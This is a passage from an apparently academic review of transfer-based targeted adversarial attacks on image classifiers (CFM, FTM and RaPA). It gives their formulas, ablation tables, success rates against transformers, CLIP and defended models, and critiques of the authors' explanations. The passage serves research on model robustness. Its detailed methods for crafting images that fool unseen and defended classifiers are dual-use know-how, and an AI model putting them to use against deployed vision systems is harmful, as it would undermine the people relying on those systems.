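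Any such preference must come from nonlinear effects. Possibly, a single feature can change only so much within the perturbation budget, so an attack that needs a larger total change must change others too. ReLU could have the opposite effect, since mixing can push five small increases below zero while leaving one large increase partly intact. Counting the features that each attack changes would settle the question, but Byun and colleagues compare only success rates.

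Some indirect evidence supports the premise that using more features improves transfer. In *RaPA*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly removed some of the source model's weights at every step to stop the attack from relying too heavily on a few of them, and targeted transfer improved. The evidence is indirect because an attack could rely on many weights while changing only a few features.

### What the ablations support

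Byun and colleagues tested the parts of CFM separately, using the mildly adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the source. They chose ten victim models that are hard to fool, five convolutional networks and five transformers. The source is not one of the ten, so the averages are transfer rates. Every attack in the table uses RDI.

| Attack | Transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|
| RDI alone | 41.0 |
| Admix | 45.5 |
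| CFM with the image's own clean features only | 55.7 |
| CFM with features of images under attack | 59.2 |
| CFM with one ratio for all channels | 61.0 |
| Full CFM | 61.9 |

The 37.0% that Byun and colleagues report for Admix in their main text needs correction. The *Appendix for Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) lists 45.5% for the same source and victim models, which fits much better with the main text's statement that own-feature mixing beats Admix by more than 10 points.

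Without the shuffle, each image is mixed only with its own clean features. This version still beats RDI alone by almost 15 points, as would be expected if those features oppose the attack in a useful way. But the result does little to establish why transfer improves, because mixing in an image's own features also weakens the perturbation that reaches the upper layers, as in ILPD. That could improve transfer without making the attack use more features.

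Restoring the shuffle adds 6.2 points. This supports the premise that opposition from other classes' features helps, although these features also make the passes more varied, which could explain some of the gain.

With a batch of 20, an image draws its own features about one time in 20, so the full method works almost entirely with other images. Byun and colleagues also tried other batch sizes:

| Batch size | Chance of drawing own features | Transfer rate (%) |
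|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 5 | 61.4 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 61.6 |
| 20 | 1 in 20 | 61.9 |
| 30 | 1 in 30 | 61.0 |

Images are mixed with their own features six times as often in the smallest batch as in the largest, yet the results differ by less than a point. The pull of these features towards the true class therefore seems to add little once other images are available. An attacker also needs only a few other photographs to get nearly the full benefit.

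Another variant stores no clean features and instead mixes in the current features of the other images in the batch, each of which is under attack with its own target class. These features carry the opposing perturbations that clean features are meant to imitate, so if the competition argument is right, they should work at least as well. This variant scored 2.7 points lower. Byun and colleagues conclude that it is important for the features to be clean. The result also fits poorly with their explanation, because the clean features did better than the perturbed features they are meant to imitate.

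The 2.7-point gap is small, though larger than the differences between batch sizes. Drawing a separate ratio for each channel gains only 0.9 points with the shuffle and loses 0.6 without it, so most of CFM's benefit does not depend on the separate ratios.

Admix also adds other images, but at the input. CFM beats it by 16.4 points, and a version of CFM that mixes only the image's own features beats it by about 10. This favours mixing features over mixing pixels, but the comparison doesn't isolate where the mixing happens, because Admix gives the added image a fixed weight of 0.2, while CFM uses ratios up to 0.75 and mixes at several layers.

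### Removing the part that identifies the class

A later experiment tests the pull towards other classes more directly. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, arranged each layer's clean features in a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position. They then used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Earlier research had found that the strongest pattern contributes most to the model's prediction, so they removed it before mixing:

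X′ = X − s₁u₁v₁ᵀ

Here X is the matrix of clean features. The vector u₁ gives the pattern's weight in each channel, v₁ gives its weight at each position, and s₁ is its strength.

Removing the pattern in clean features that pulls the prediction towards their own class raised the average success rate over ten convolutional victims from 78.4% to 80.4%, with the adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the source. If clean features worked mainly through this pull, removing the pattern should have made them less useful. Weng and colleagues' choice to mix only in convolutional layers cannot explain the gain, because mixing in ResNet-50's last layer has no effect with the logit loss.

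They also varied the strength of the pattern, this time with a cross-entropy loss that rescales the logits. The table shows averages over the same ten victims for the robust ResNet-50, and over the other nine for DenseNet-121, which is one of the ten.

| Strongest pattern in the clean features | Robust ResNet-50 as source (%) | DenseNet-121 as source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 85.1 | 72.0 |
| Halved | 84.0 | 69.1 |
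| Raised by half | 81.9 | 70.0 |
| Doubled | 80.5 | 70.9 |

Transfer from the robust ResNet-50 falls steadily as the pattern gets stronger, the opposite of what one would expect from the pull towards other classes. Removing the pattern also works best with DenseNet-121 as the source model, but the other three results show no steady fall as the pattern gets stronger.

According to Weng and colleagues, the gain arises because the strongest pattern is closely tied to the source model, so removing it makes the attack less dependent on that model. Another possible, simpler explanation is that removing the largest part of the clean features makes them smaller, which changes how much the mixing disturbs the source. An experiment could separate these explanations by removing the pattern and then rescaling the remaining features to their original size.

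Taken together, these experiments support mixing in other images' features much better than they support competition between classes as the reason it works.

### How much mixing is best

The appendix reports transfer rates for nine combinations of p and α_max, again from the robust ResNet-50 to the ten difficult victims:

| Mixing probability p | α_max = 0.5 | α_max = 0.75 | α_max = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
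| 0.05 | 52.5 | 57.2 | 60.4 |
| 0.10 | 58.0 | 61.9 | 60.1 |
| 0.15 | 60.5 | 58.9 | 50.3 |

Transfer varies by almost 12 points across the full range of these settings, although Byun and colleagues' conclusion that CFM is not very sensitive to them holds near the best combination. Most of the variation follows the product of p and α_max, which is proportional to the average amount of mixing per layer. Transfer rises until the product reaches 0.075, the value for the chosen settings, and then declines, so an attacker who mixes more often should mix less heavily. The tuning used the same victims as the ablations, so the 61.9% may be slightly inflated. However, Byun and colleagues used the same settings for all their ImageNet sources.

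By the simplified calculation used for DHF, only about 15% of the final signal comes from the image under attack at CFM's best setting, which is similar to DHF's share. The calculation uses 50 eligible layers, each replacing 3.75% of its output on average (0.9625⁵⁰ ≈ 0.15). But CFM's share varies greatly from pass to pass, and most of the replacement comes from other images.

The *Supplementary Material for Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2025) directly measures the disturbance. Liang and colleagues passed unaltered images through a source model that mixed in clean features and counted how many it still classified correctly. The model also made small learned changes to the features, so they repeated the test with those changes but without the mixing.

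| Mixing probability p | Accuracy with mixing (%) | Accuracy without mixing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.9 | 79.8 |
| 0.2 | 28.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 67.0 |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 65.3 |

At p = 0.1, the source misclassifies almost half of the unaltered images, so the mixing breaks Lin and colleagues' rule that an input transformation should leave the loss on a clean image about the same. CFM apparently still works because a targeted run averages its gradients over hundreds of steps, each with different mixing. But at p = 1, where the source recognises hardly anything, Liang and colleagues' attack almost always failed.

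Together, the two tests suggest that mixing should be strong enough to interfere with the source model's prediction in many passes, but not in nearly all of them. Such interference would be expected under the competition argument, but also under any other account in which heavy random changes to the source model improve transfer.

### Transfer rates on ImageNet

The next table compares CFM on the ImageNet-compatible set with RDI, which it builds on, and with ODI, the strongest earlier method in these tests. Each figure is an average of the results for individual victim models, which never include the source model.

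| Source and victims | RDI (%) | ODI (%) | CFM with RDI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, nine convolutional victims | 44.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| Inception-v3, nine convolutional victims | 4.9 | 21.7 | 32.9 |
| Standard ResNet-50, five transformers | 5.7 | 20.4 | 21.8 |
| Robust ResNet-50, five transformers | 29.1 | 42.7 | 50.7 |

With Inception-v3 as the source model, CFM multiplies the average transfer rate to the other models by almost seven. Byun and colleagues report averages that include the source, and these less than triple, from 14.2% to 39.2%. Success on Inception-v3 itself falls slightly, from 98.7% to 95.9%, so the attack fits its source a little less closely.

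CFM makes transfer success less dependent on the source model but does not remove the dependence. Against convolutional victims, adversarial images generated on Inception-v3 with CFM transfer less well than those generated on ResNet-50 with only RDI. Replacing the standard ResNet-50 with the robust one more than doubles CFM's success rate on transformers.

CFM has the best average in every row, but ODI is close behind on transformers when the source is the standard ResNet-50. With that source, ODI beats CFM on five of the 14 victims, including three of the five transformers. CFM's lead on the transformers comes mainly from LeViT, where it succeeds on 46.1% of images and ODI on 37.0%. Both succeed on close to 5% of images against ViT, the standard vision transformer.

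These results depend heavily on using CFM together with RDI. The appendix also tests the two separately on the ten difficult victims:

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 as source (%) | Robust ResNet-50 as source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| RDI only | 17.5 | 41.0 |
| CFM only | 9.3 | 47.1 |
| CFM and RDI | 42.8 | 61.9 |

From the standard source, CFM alone does worse than RDI alone, but the combination does much better than expected from their separate gains. Random resizing and feature mixing seem to correct different weaknesses. From the robust source, CFM is the stronger of the two, although adding RDI still improves it by almost 15 points.

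For this source and kind of attack, RDI raises the success rate both with and without CFM, whereas Jiang and Chen found that random resizing makes robust sources worse. Their attacks were untargeted, and their sources were trained with a different form of adversarial training. Either difference could explain the conflict.

Adding more methods helps only some sources. Adding SI, which averages gradients over darkened copies of the image, to CFM and RDI raises the rate from 42.8% to 53.0% for the standard ResNet-50 but lowers it from 61.9% to 61.0% for the robust ResNet-50. Adding Admix or variance tuning (VT), which corrects each gradient using gradients from random points near the current image, also helps the standard source and hurts the robust one. With the robust source, these additions may push the total disturbance past its best level, as too much mixing does.

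### Other sources and several sources at once

Liang and colleagues tested CFM with ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 together as source models. The attack averaged 58.7% over ten other victim models, five of them transformers, compared with 44.3% over the same ten when ResNet-50 was the only source. A second source can therefore help CFM even if it transfers poorly by itself.

Their supplementary results also include transformers as sources. In ViT, the grid does not shrink from layer to layer, so the size rule does not separate deep layers from shallow ones. For this model, Liang and colleagues used the outputs of all the fully connected layers in its blocks.

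| Source and victims | RDI (%) | SI with RDI (%) | CFM with RDI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ten convolutional victims | 4.5 | 12.7 | 17.4 |
| ViT, four other transformers | 21.3 | 57.6 | 43.4 |

CFM improves considerably on RDI for both groups, but the older SI beats it by 14 points against other transformers. CFM therefore does not outperform input transformations with every source model. Its rule for choosing layers may be part of the problem, because it relies on a property of convolutional networks that ViT lacks.

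Wang and colleagues benchmarked CFM from a ResNet-50 under common settings, and it performed best of the seven targeted attacks in its category. Its success rate averaged 47.6% over the seven undefended victim models but stayed below 1% against four of the five defences.

### Computation time

Like RDI, CFM needs only one gradient per step. Its extra work is the initial pass and the mixing, which is simple arithmetic on features that the source model computes anyway. The table gives the average time to attack one image with ResNet-50 as the source model. Byun and colleagues used a Titan Xp graphics card, and Liang and colleagues used a newer RTX 3090.

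| Attack | Titan Xp (seconds) | RTX 3090 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| RDI | 3.29 | 1.23 |
| CFM with RDI | 3.72 | 1.39 |
| Admix with RDI | 9.73 | 3.55 |
| ODI | 9.05 | 4.38 |
| VT with RDI | 19.83 | 7.16 |

On both cards, CFM adds about 13% to RDI's time. Admix takes about 2.5 times as long as CFM because it calculates three gradients per step, even without its scaled copies. VT takes about five times as long because it samples five nearby points at every step. ODI takes about 2.4 times as long as CFM on the older card and 3.2 times as long on the newer one because it renders a 3D object for each gradient.

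Admix averages three times as many gradients per step as CFM but transfers less well, so extra computation cannot explain CFM's advantage. CFM does use more memory, because it stores the clean features of every image in the batch at every eligible layer until the run ends.

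## Learned feature perturbations and random parameter pruning

Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) draws its clean features at random, so a given mixture may hinder the attack or help it. Liang and colleagues wanted a disturbance that reliably hinders it, so their method, Feature Tuning Mixup (FTM), keeps CFM's mixing and adds a small perturbation to the features of each eligible layer. The attacker learns these perturbations during the run to push the source model away from the target class.

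### How FTM learns its perturbations

Write L for the loss that a targeted attack lowers, here the logit loss, and Δ for the perturbations at all the eligible layers. FTM aims to solve a min-max problem:

min over x, max over Δ: L(f(x; Δ), target class)

The inner maximization finds the feature perturbation that harms the attack most, and the outer minimization finds the image that still comes closest to the target class under that perturbation. An earlier attack, RAP, sets up a similar min-max problem with perturbations of the image, but it needs many extra gradients at every step to find a harmful perturbation. FTM instead improves its perturbations gradually over the whole run.

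Each attack step has four parts:

- At every eligible layer, the attacker adds that layer's stored perturbation to the current features.
- With probability p = 0.1 per layer, the attacker then mixes the result with clean features, exactly as in CFM.
- One backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and to the perturbations at the mixed layers.
- The attacker changes the image to lower the loss, and changes the perturbations at the mixed layers to raise it. The other perturbations stay as they were.

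At a mixed layer with current features f, clean features c and perturbation Δ, the two operations are

f̄ = f + β‖f‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

f′ = (1 − α) ⊙ f̄ + α ⊙ c

The double bars denote Euclidean length, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero at the start, when Δ is zero. The formula rescales Δ to β times the length of the features, so only the direction of Δ matters. Liang and colleagues set β to 0.01.

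Suppose a layer has just two features, with values 3 and 4. The feature vector has length 5, so the perturbation has length 0.05. If Δ is (6, −8), the perturbation changes the features to 3.03 and 3.96. Mixing in clean values of 1 and 2 at a ratio of 0.5 then gives 2.015 and 2.98. Here, the mixing moves the features about 28 times as far as the learned perturbation does.

A change this small can still matter because it follows the gradient across tens of thousands of features. Small changes to pixels can fool a classifier for the same reason. FTM also makes such a change at every eligible layer in every pass.

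Using a single backward pass reduces FTM's computation, but FTM then solves the min-max problem only approximately. Each image step uses the perturbations from earlier steps rather than the worst ones for the current image. With p = 0.1, a layer's perturbation also changes only about 30 times in a 300-step run.

### Transfer rates and cost

Liang and colleagues also tested an ensemble form, FTM-E, which applies FTM independently to two copies of the source model and attacks both at once. The table shows transfer rates after 300 steps with random resizing (RDI). Its averages for convolutional victims are calculated from the individual results because the published averages for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 include the source model.

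| Source and victims | CFM (%) | FTM (%) | FTM-E (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, nine convolutional victims | 72.0 | 75.1 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-50, five transformers | 21.8 | 26.7 | 29.8 |
| Inception-v3, nine convolutional victims | 32.9 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| Inception-v3, five transformers | 8.9 | 11.5 | 15.3 |
| LeViT, seven convolutional victims | 31.0 | 46.1 | 54.2 |

With ResNet-50 as the source model, FTM improves on CFM most for victims that differ from the source. It gains 7.3 points on Inception-v4 and 7.2 on Twins, a transformer, but does slightly worse than CFM on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The success rate on ResNet-50 itself falls from 98.4% to 97.9%. One would expect this pattern from an attack that fits its source a little less closely.

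The largest gain comes when the source model is LeViT, a small transformer whose grid shrinks from layer to layer as in a convolutional network. FTM adds only 1.1 points against ten convolutional victims when the source is ViT, the standard vision transformer. Giving one of FTM-E's two copies the image at half brightness, as in the scale-invariant method, raises the transfer rate there from 21.7% to 34.2%, with almost no change in computation time.

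With ResNet-50 as the source, FTM takes 1.54 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, compared with 1.39 for CFM. FTM-E takes 2.92 seconds because it computes two gradients per step, so comparing it with single-copy CFM would be unfair. Liang and colleagues therefore also ran CFM on several copies. FTM did better at every ensemble size, and FTM with two copies beat CFM with five, so the extra gradients do not explain FTM's lead.

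It is less certain whether the learning itself explains the effect. A comparison with random perturbations of the same length would help settle this, but the published tests vary only the size of the learned perturbations. Performance was stable for β below 0.02 and dropped sharply above 0.04.

### Too much mixing leaves no usable classifier

Learned perturbations cannot replace clean features. When Liang and colleagues ran FTM without mixing in clean features, its success rate at the usual p = 0.1 was lower than with them. But as p rose to 1, the success rate hardly changed without clean features, while the full method's rate fell sharply.

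This difference comes from the disturbed source's accuracy on unaltered images, which at p = 1 is 3.8% with mixing and 65.3% without. Most of the drop in accuracy with mixing occurs by p = 0.3, where the *Supplementary Material for Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* reports 14.0%.

Without mixing, p controls only how often the attacker updates each perturbation. The perturbation's size stays at 1% of the features, which limits the harm. Mixing has no such limit, because each additional mixed layer removes more of the current image. At p = 1, each layer keeps 62.5% of its current features on average. In the simplified network without skip connections, 50 layers would leave less than a ten-billionth of the original signal (0.625⁵⁰). The real source's accuracy is still above the 0.1% expected from guessing, probably because skip connections let some information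 through.

An attack needs a gradient that shows how the pixels affect the target logit. When nearly all the features come from other images, that logit depends mostly on the random mixture, and averaging over 300 steps cannot restore information that hardly any step contains. Disturbing the source model more strongly therefore makes the gradient less informative.

The objection that clean features are poorly aimed is correct, but they contribute more to transfer than the learned perturbations do. Aiming the disturbance helps in a different way, because a very small one can then oppose the attack with little loss of accuracy.

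### Random Parameter Pruning

The same trade-off arises when the attacker perturbs the source model's weights. Su and colleagues found that adversarial images depend heavily on a small share of these weights, so their Random Parameter Pruning Attack (RaPA) sets a random selection of parameters to zero before each gradient calculation.

The method grew out of an experiment reported in *A Simple DropConnect Approach to Transfer-based Targeted Attack* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents it under an earlier name. Randomly masking features raised RDI's average success rate from 42.0% to 63.0%, while masking parts of the pixel perturbation raised it only to 48.7%. CFM reached 66.1%, so random feature masking achieved much of CFM's gain without using other images. However, these averages cover 16 models, including the source, ResNet-50.

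RaPA replaces the parameters θ with

θ′ = M ⊙ θ, where each Mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise

Here p is the chance of removing one parameter, not CFM's mixing probability. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw new masks and apply them to a fresh copy of the source model.
2. Transform the image at random and compute the gradient of the logit loss on the masked model.
3. Repeat this S times, with new masks each time, and average the gradients.
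4. Update the image with momentum and clip it to the perturbation budget.

The masks apply to linear (fully connected) layers and to normalisation layers, which rescale each channel to a standard range, then multiply it by a learned scale and add a learned shift. The best p depends on the source model. Su and colleagues used 0.05 for ResNet-50, 0.04 for DenseNet-121, 0.02 for Inception-v3 and 0.01 for ViT.

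They tested the choice of layers on ResNet-50, again averaging over 16 models including the source:

| Layers with random pruning | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Fully connected only | 41.1 |
| Convolutional only | 65.1 |
| Normalisation only | 72.1 |
| Normalisation and fully connected | 72.4 |
| All three | 69.2 |

Nearly all of RaPA's benefit comes from pruning the normalisation layers, which hold about 53,000 of ResNet-50's 25.6 million parameters. At p = 0.05, RaPA sets about 2,700 of these to zero in each pass. That is enough because each scale parameter multiplies a whole channel. If a mask sets the scale to zero, the channel equals its learned shift at every position and for every image.

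On ResNet-50, RaPA removes entire channels, which makes it somewhat like a feature method such as DHF, which replaces random features with a mean. Masking individual weights matters more in ViT, where linear layers contain most of the parameters. Pruning only the linear layers averaged 63.9%, compared with 58.6% for only the normalisation layers and 65.2% for both.

Su and colleagues suggest that pruning convolutional weights helps less because these weights are sparser and the attack relies less on a few of them. They do not test this explanation separately.

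### The penalty on parameter importance

Su and colleagues explain RaPA with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. They apply it to the loss as a function of the source model's parameters, then average over all possible masks:

E[L(M ⊙ θ)] ≈ L(θ) + (p(1 − p)/2) · Σ (∂²L/∂θᵢ²) · θᵢ²

The left side is the average loss over the random masks. On the right, the first term is the loss on the intact source model and the sum is a penalty. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a mask entry, so a masked parameter has variance p(1 − p)θᵢ². Randomness in a parameter changes the average loss by about half the curvature times this variance.

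Multiplying a parameter's curvature by its squared value estimates how much removing the parameter would affect the loss. Researchers have long used this measure of importance to shrink networks. A parameter with value 2 and curvature 3 has an importance of 12, and with p = 0.05 it adds 0.285 to the penalty. An attacker who lowers the average loss therefore has a reason to prefer images whose success does not depend on highly important parameters.

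However, the expansion leaves out a term. Random pruning also shrinks the average parameter to (1 − p)θ, which changes the loss by roughly −p Σ θᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ. Su and colleagues ignore this change because p is small, but for small p the penalty is also roughly proportional to p. Dropping the term would be safe if the weights minimized the loss. After training, they roughly minimize the training loss, but there is no reason to expect them to minimize the loss on an adversarial image.

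The penalty depends on total importance, so one parameter with importance 10 counts as much as ten with importance 1 each. An attack that lowers the penalty may spread its reliance over more parameters, but the formula doesn't require it.

The result of pruning only ResNet-50's fully connected layer does fit the derivation well. This layer produces the logits, and the target logit is a linear function of its weights. With the logit loss, the curvature is therefore zero and the penalty disappears. Pruning this layer alone should not help on average, and it gave 41.1%, about the same as RDI without pruning.

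### Why random pruning beats selective pruning

Su and colleagues prune parameters at random instead of targeting the important ones, which an attack may rely on too much. Finding the important parameters accurately requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Removing them also quickly ruins the source model as a classifier, and the resulting images may not fool even the intact source model.

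Earlier methods instead removed parameters that matter little. Wang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*, developed an attack that prunes only weights with small absolute values. Another attack, MUP, removes weights with low estimated importance. When attacks generated on ResNet-50 were tested against five transformers and CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, the average success rate was 12.1% for pruning by weight size, 20.7% for MUP and 45.0% for RaPA. Pruning unimportant weights keeps the source model accurate but may change it too little.

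Su and colleagues examined this balance by measuring the pruned models' diversity, as the difference between their output probabilities, and their usefulness, as their accuracy. As p rose, diversity increased and accuracy fell. The attack's success rate peaked at an intermediate value, p = 0.05. Pruning therefore has an optimal level of disturbance to the source model, as feature mixing does.

RaPA's measured advantage also depends on the choice of p. On ResNet-50, its success rate averaged 66.3% over values of p from 0.01 to 0.09, about the same as CFM's 66.1%, and peaked at 72.4%. It beat every rival by more than two points for p between 0.03 and 0.07, so p does not have to be exact. But Su and colleagues chose a separate p for each source, whereas Byun and colleagues used one pair of settings for all their ImageNet sources.

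### RaPA against CFM and FTM

For their main comparison, Su and colleagues ran every method for 1,000 steps with five gradients per step, about 17 times the usual computation for CFM. The table shows transfer rates, again excluding the source model where it was among the victims. They reported FTM for only two of these combinations.

| Source and victims | CFM (%) | FTM (%) | RaPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
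| ResNet-50, nine convolutional victims | 85.3 | – | 88.0 |
| ResNet-50, five transformers and CLIP | 32.2 | 33.3 | 45.0 |
| DenseNet-121, nine convolutional victims | 73.0 | – | 84.7 |
| DenseNet-121, five transformers and CLIP | 22.3 | 22.8 | 40.3 |
| Inception-v3, nine convolutional victims | 50.1 | – | 64.7 |
| Inception-v3, five transformers and CLIP | 19.2 | – | 27.8 |
| ViT, ten convolutional victims | 40.1 | – | 51.2 |

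RaPA leads in every row. Its advantage is largest, at 18 points, for attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to transformers and CLIP, and smallest where CFM already does very well.

FTM's advantage over CFM almost disappears in these longer runs. On the five transformers alone, with ResNet-50 as the source model, FTM beats CFM by 1.1 points, compared with 4.9 points in the 300-step tests by Liang and colleagues. The gap may be smaller because CFM benefits from averaging over many more random mixtures, which leaves less for learned perturbations to add. The two teams' implementations may also differ.

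Su and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 attack with three amounts of computation and found that giving every method more computation favoured RaPA. Their averages include the source model, so the corresponding transfer rates would be about two or three points lower for CFM and RaPA.

| Gradients per step × steps | RDI (%) | Admix (%) | CFM (%) | RaPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 300 | 37.5 | 39.9 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
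| 5 × 500 | 41.2 | 50.8 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| 10 × 1,500 | 41.6 | 53.5 | 67.0 | 74.2 |

CFM outperforms RaPA at the usual 300 gradients. RaPA overtakes it at 2,500 gradients, and a further sixfold increase adds only 3.8 points. A single random mask probably gives a noisy gradient, and averaging over several masks reduces the noise. FTM is missing from this comparison, but its 300-step results suggest that it would also beat RaPA at 300 gradients.

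The ranking also holds against defended models. With ResNet-50 as the source model, RaPA reached the target class on 43.2% of images for an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, compared with 13.8% for CFM. Against a defence that removes noise before classification, the rates were 25.7% for RaPA and 15.2% for CFM. Against DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to clean the input, they were 4.0% and 0.5%.

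RaPA's lead is much larger on three newer source models. With MambaVision-T, which combines attention with another way of passing information between image patches, RaPA averaged 63.8% success on convolutional victims and CFM 12.5%, though both succeeded on about 90% of images on MambaVision-T itself. CFM's perturbations therefore transfer badly from this model, which Su and colleagues take as proof that CFM overfits to its source. But CFM's rule for choosing layers was designed for convolutional networks, and a different choice might do better.

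A test on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble ImageNet's test images, shows how much can depend on such details. With ViT as the source and convolutional networks as victims, RaPA averaged 73.0%, CFM 56.6% and FTM 20.3%. This contradicts the results of Liang and colleagues, in which FTM slightly outperformed CFM with the same kind of source. But with ResNet-50 as the source and transformers as victims, FTM beat CFM by 54.7% to 52.9%, so the problem seems specific to how FTM runs on ViT.

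Random pruning also combines well with a better source model. DSM retrains the source on another model's output probabilities and on mixed images. Attacks from a DSM-trained ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 20.6% against five transformers and CLIP. Adding RaPA raised this to 58.3%, compared with 45.0% for RaPA with the ordinary ResNet-50.

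## Why feature mixing helps

The success rates show that feature mixing improves transfer, but not why. There are four main explanations, and each leads to a testable prediction.

| Explanation | What mixing does | What a test should find |
|---|---|---|
| More features | Stops the attack from relying on a few features of the source | The image still works after a few important parts of the source are removed |
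| Aligned gradients | Keeps the source's gradient close to those of other models | Source and victim gradients have a higher cosine similarity during the run |
| Imitation of an ensemble | Turns one source into many slightly different models | Transfer improves with the variety of mixtures, and mixing adds less when the attacker has several real models |
| Flat region | Leads to an image where small changes hardly affect the loss | Other ways of flattening the loss bring a similar gain |

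These explanations overlap. Suppose that one feature has the current value f and the clean value c, and that the attack draws the mixing ratio α at random. A Taylor expansion like the one behind RaPA, the random pruning attack, gives the average loss:

E[L] ≈ L(f̄) + ½ · L″(f̄) · Var(α) · (c − f)²

Here f̄ is the average mixed value and L″ is the curvature of the loss. Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) draws α uniformly between 0 and 0.75, so its variance is 0.047. With f = 4, c = −2 and a curvature of 0.2, the second term adds about 0.17 to the loss. An attack that lowers its average loss over many mixtures therefore tends to lower the curvature too, so imitating an ensemble and finding a flat region are partly the same thing. The approximation is rough because CFM changes features a lot, and it describes flatness with respect to features, not pixels.

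### Removing parameters from the source

A pilot study by Su and colleagues most directly tests whether attacks rely on too little of the source model. They computed targeted images on ResNet-50 with eight attacks. For each image, they then removed some of the model's parameters and checked whether it still classified the image as the target class.

They define a parameter's importance as in the RaPA penalty, as its curvature times its squared value, but they estimated it from the gradient, which is cheaper to compute:

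importance of θᵢ ≈ (θᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ)²

The product inside the brackets estimates how much the loss would change if θᵢ became zero. A parameter with value 2 and gradient 0.3 has an importance of 0.36. A value of −2 with the same gradient gives the same importance, although setting that parameter to zero would move the loss in the opposite direction. The score is therefore high for influential parameters, whether they help or hinder the attack.

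This shortcut does not always match the definition. With the logit loss, the weights in ResNet-50's last layer have zero curvature, so by the definition none of them matters, but the shortcut gives many of them a positive score.

Su and colleagues removed 0.5% of the parameters, or about 128,000, using DepGraph, a tool that removes interdependent parameters in groups. In a convolutional network, such a group usually contains all the parameters attached to one channel, so removing it is close to switching off a feature.

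Before the removal, every attack succeeded on 98% to 99% of images. Removing the least important 0.5% changed this by at most 0.2 points. The next table shows the effect of removing the most important 0.5%. It also gives the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly importance is spread, and transfer rates from the same paper, excluding the source model.

| Attack | Success on source after removal (%) | Gini coefficient | Nine convolutional victims (%) | Five transformers and CLIP (%) |
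|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 16.0 | 0.32 | 35.2 | 2.3 |
| ODI | 19.9 | 0.33 | 73.0 | 24.8 |
| RDI | 28.6 | 0.30 | 57.6 | 9.2 |
| Admix | 29.9 | 0.12 | 70.5 | 17.1 |
| SI | 31.9 | 0.21 | 69.9 | 18.4 |
| BSR | 36.7 | 0.25 | 72.5 | 17.7 |
| CFM | 51.3 | 0.19 | 85.3 | 32.2 |
| RaPA | 64.5 | 0.08 | 88.0 | 45.0 |

About half of CFM's images still work after the removal, compared with fewer than a third of those made with RDI alone. One would expect this if mixing makes the attack use more features.

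However, the test lacks two controls. Su and colleagues do not report whether the reduced model still recognises ordinary photographs. If removing the parameters that matter most for a photograph of a dog also stops the model from recognising the dog, then dependence on a few parameters is normal for this network, not specific to adversarial images. They also do not compare images whose target logits lead by the same margin. An image with a target logit far above all others can keep its target classification after more parameters are removed, even if it relies on few features.

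CFM and RaPA also have a built-in advantage here. Both compute gradients on a disturbed source model, so their images are optimized from the start to fool a damaged model, whereas DI and ODI change only the input.

### What the Gini coefficient measures here

The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, is 0 if all parameters are equally important and close to 1 if a single parameter has all the importance. Su and colleagues calculated it for each layer and averaged the results. To bring out the differences between parameters, they first replaced each importance score s with eˢ. An invented layer with just two parameters shows the effect of this step:

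| Importance scores | Gini of the scores | Gini after the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

One parameter is three times as important as the other in both rows, but the reported coefficient would differ greatly. A low coefficient can therefore mean either that importance is evenly spread or that all the scores are small. The coefficient for RaPA in convolutional layers is 0.00. Very small scores are the more likely reason, since thousands of weights are unlikely to be equally important.

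The average also counts every layer equally. ResNet-50 has as many normalisation layers as convolutional ones, and the convolutional layers' coefficients are all close to zero. Most of the difference between attacks therefore comes from the few parameters in the normalisation layers.

### Two attacks that do not fit

Even reliance on parameters does not fully explain why some attacks transfer better than others. If it did, the attacks that survive the removal best and spread importance most evenly would also transfer best. In the targeted experiments by Byun and colleagues, ODI, which shows the source model the image printed on 3D objects, transferred far better than RDI from a standard ResNet-50. Yet 19.9% of ODI's images survive the removal, compared with 28.6% of RDI's.

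ODI also transfers better than RDI in the experiments by Su and colleagues, by 15 points on both groups of victims. Differences between the papers therefore do not explain the mismatch in those figures, even though Su and colleagues gave every attack far more computation.

Admix is the other exception. Its Gini coefficient is lower than CFM's (0.12 against 0.19), yet its transfer success is about 15 points lower on both groups. Su and colleagues ran Admix with five darkened copies of each image, as in SI. SI also has a lower coefficient than RDI, so the darkening may partly explain Admix's low coefficient.

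Across the eight attacks, the rank correlation between how well an attack survives the removal and its average transfer rate over the 15 victims is 0.76. Without ODI, the two rankings are identical. Evenness, measured by the Gini coefficient, has a correlation of only 0.45 with transfer. With eight attacks, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and these attacks are not independent because several include RDI.

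Surviving the removal is therefore a fairly good sign that an attack will transfer, but ODI shows that an attack can transfer well without surviving it. Printing the image on objects may favour patterns that other models recognise from many viewpoints, even if the source model uses only a few channels to detect them.

### Masking important parameters during the attack

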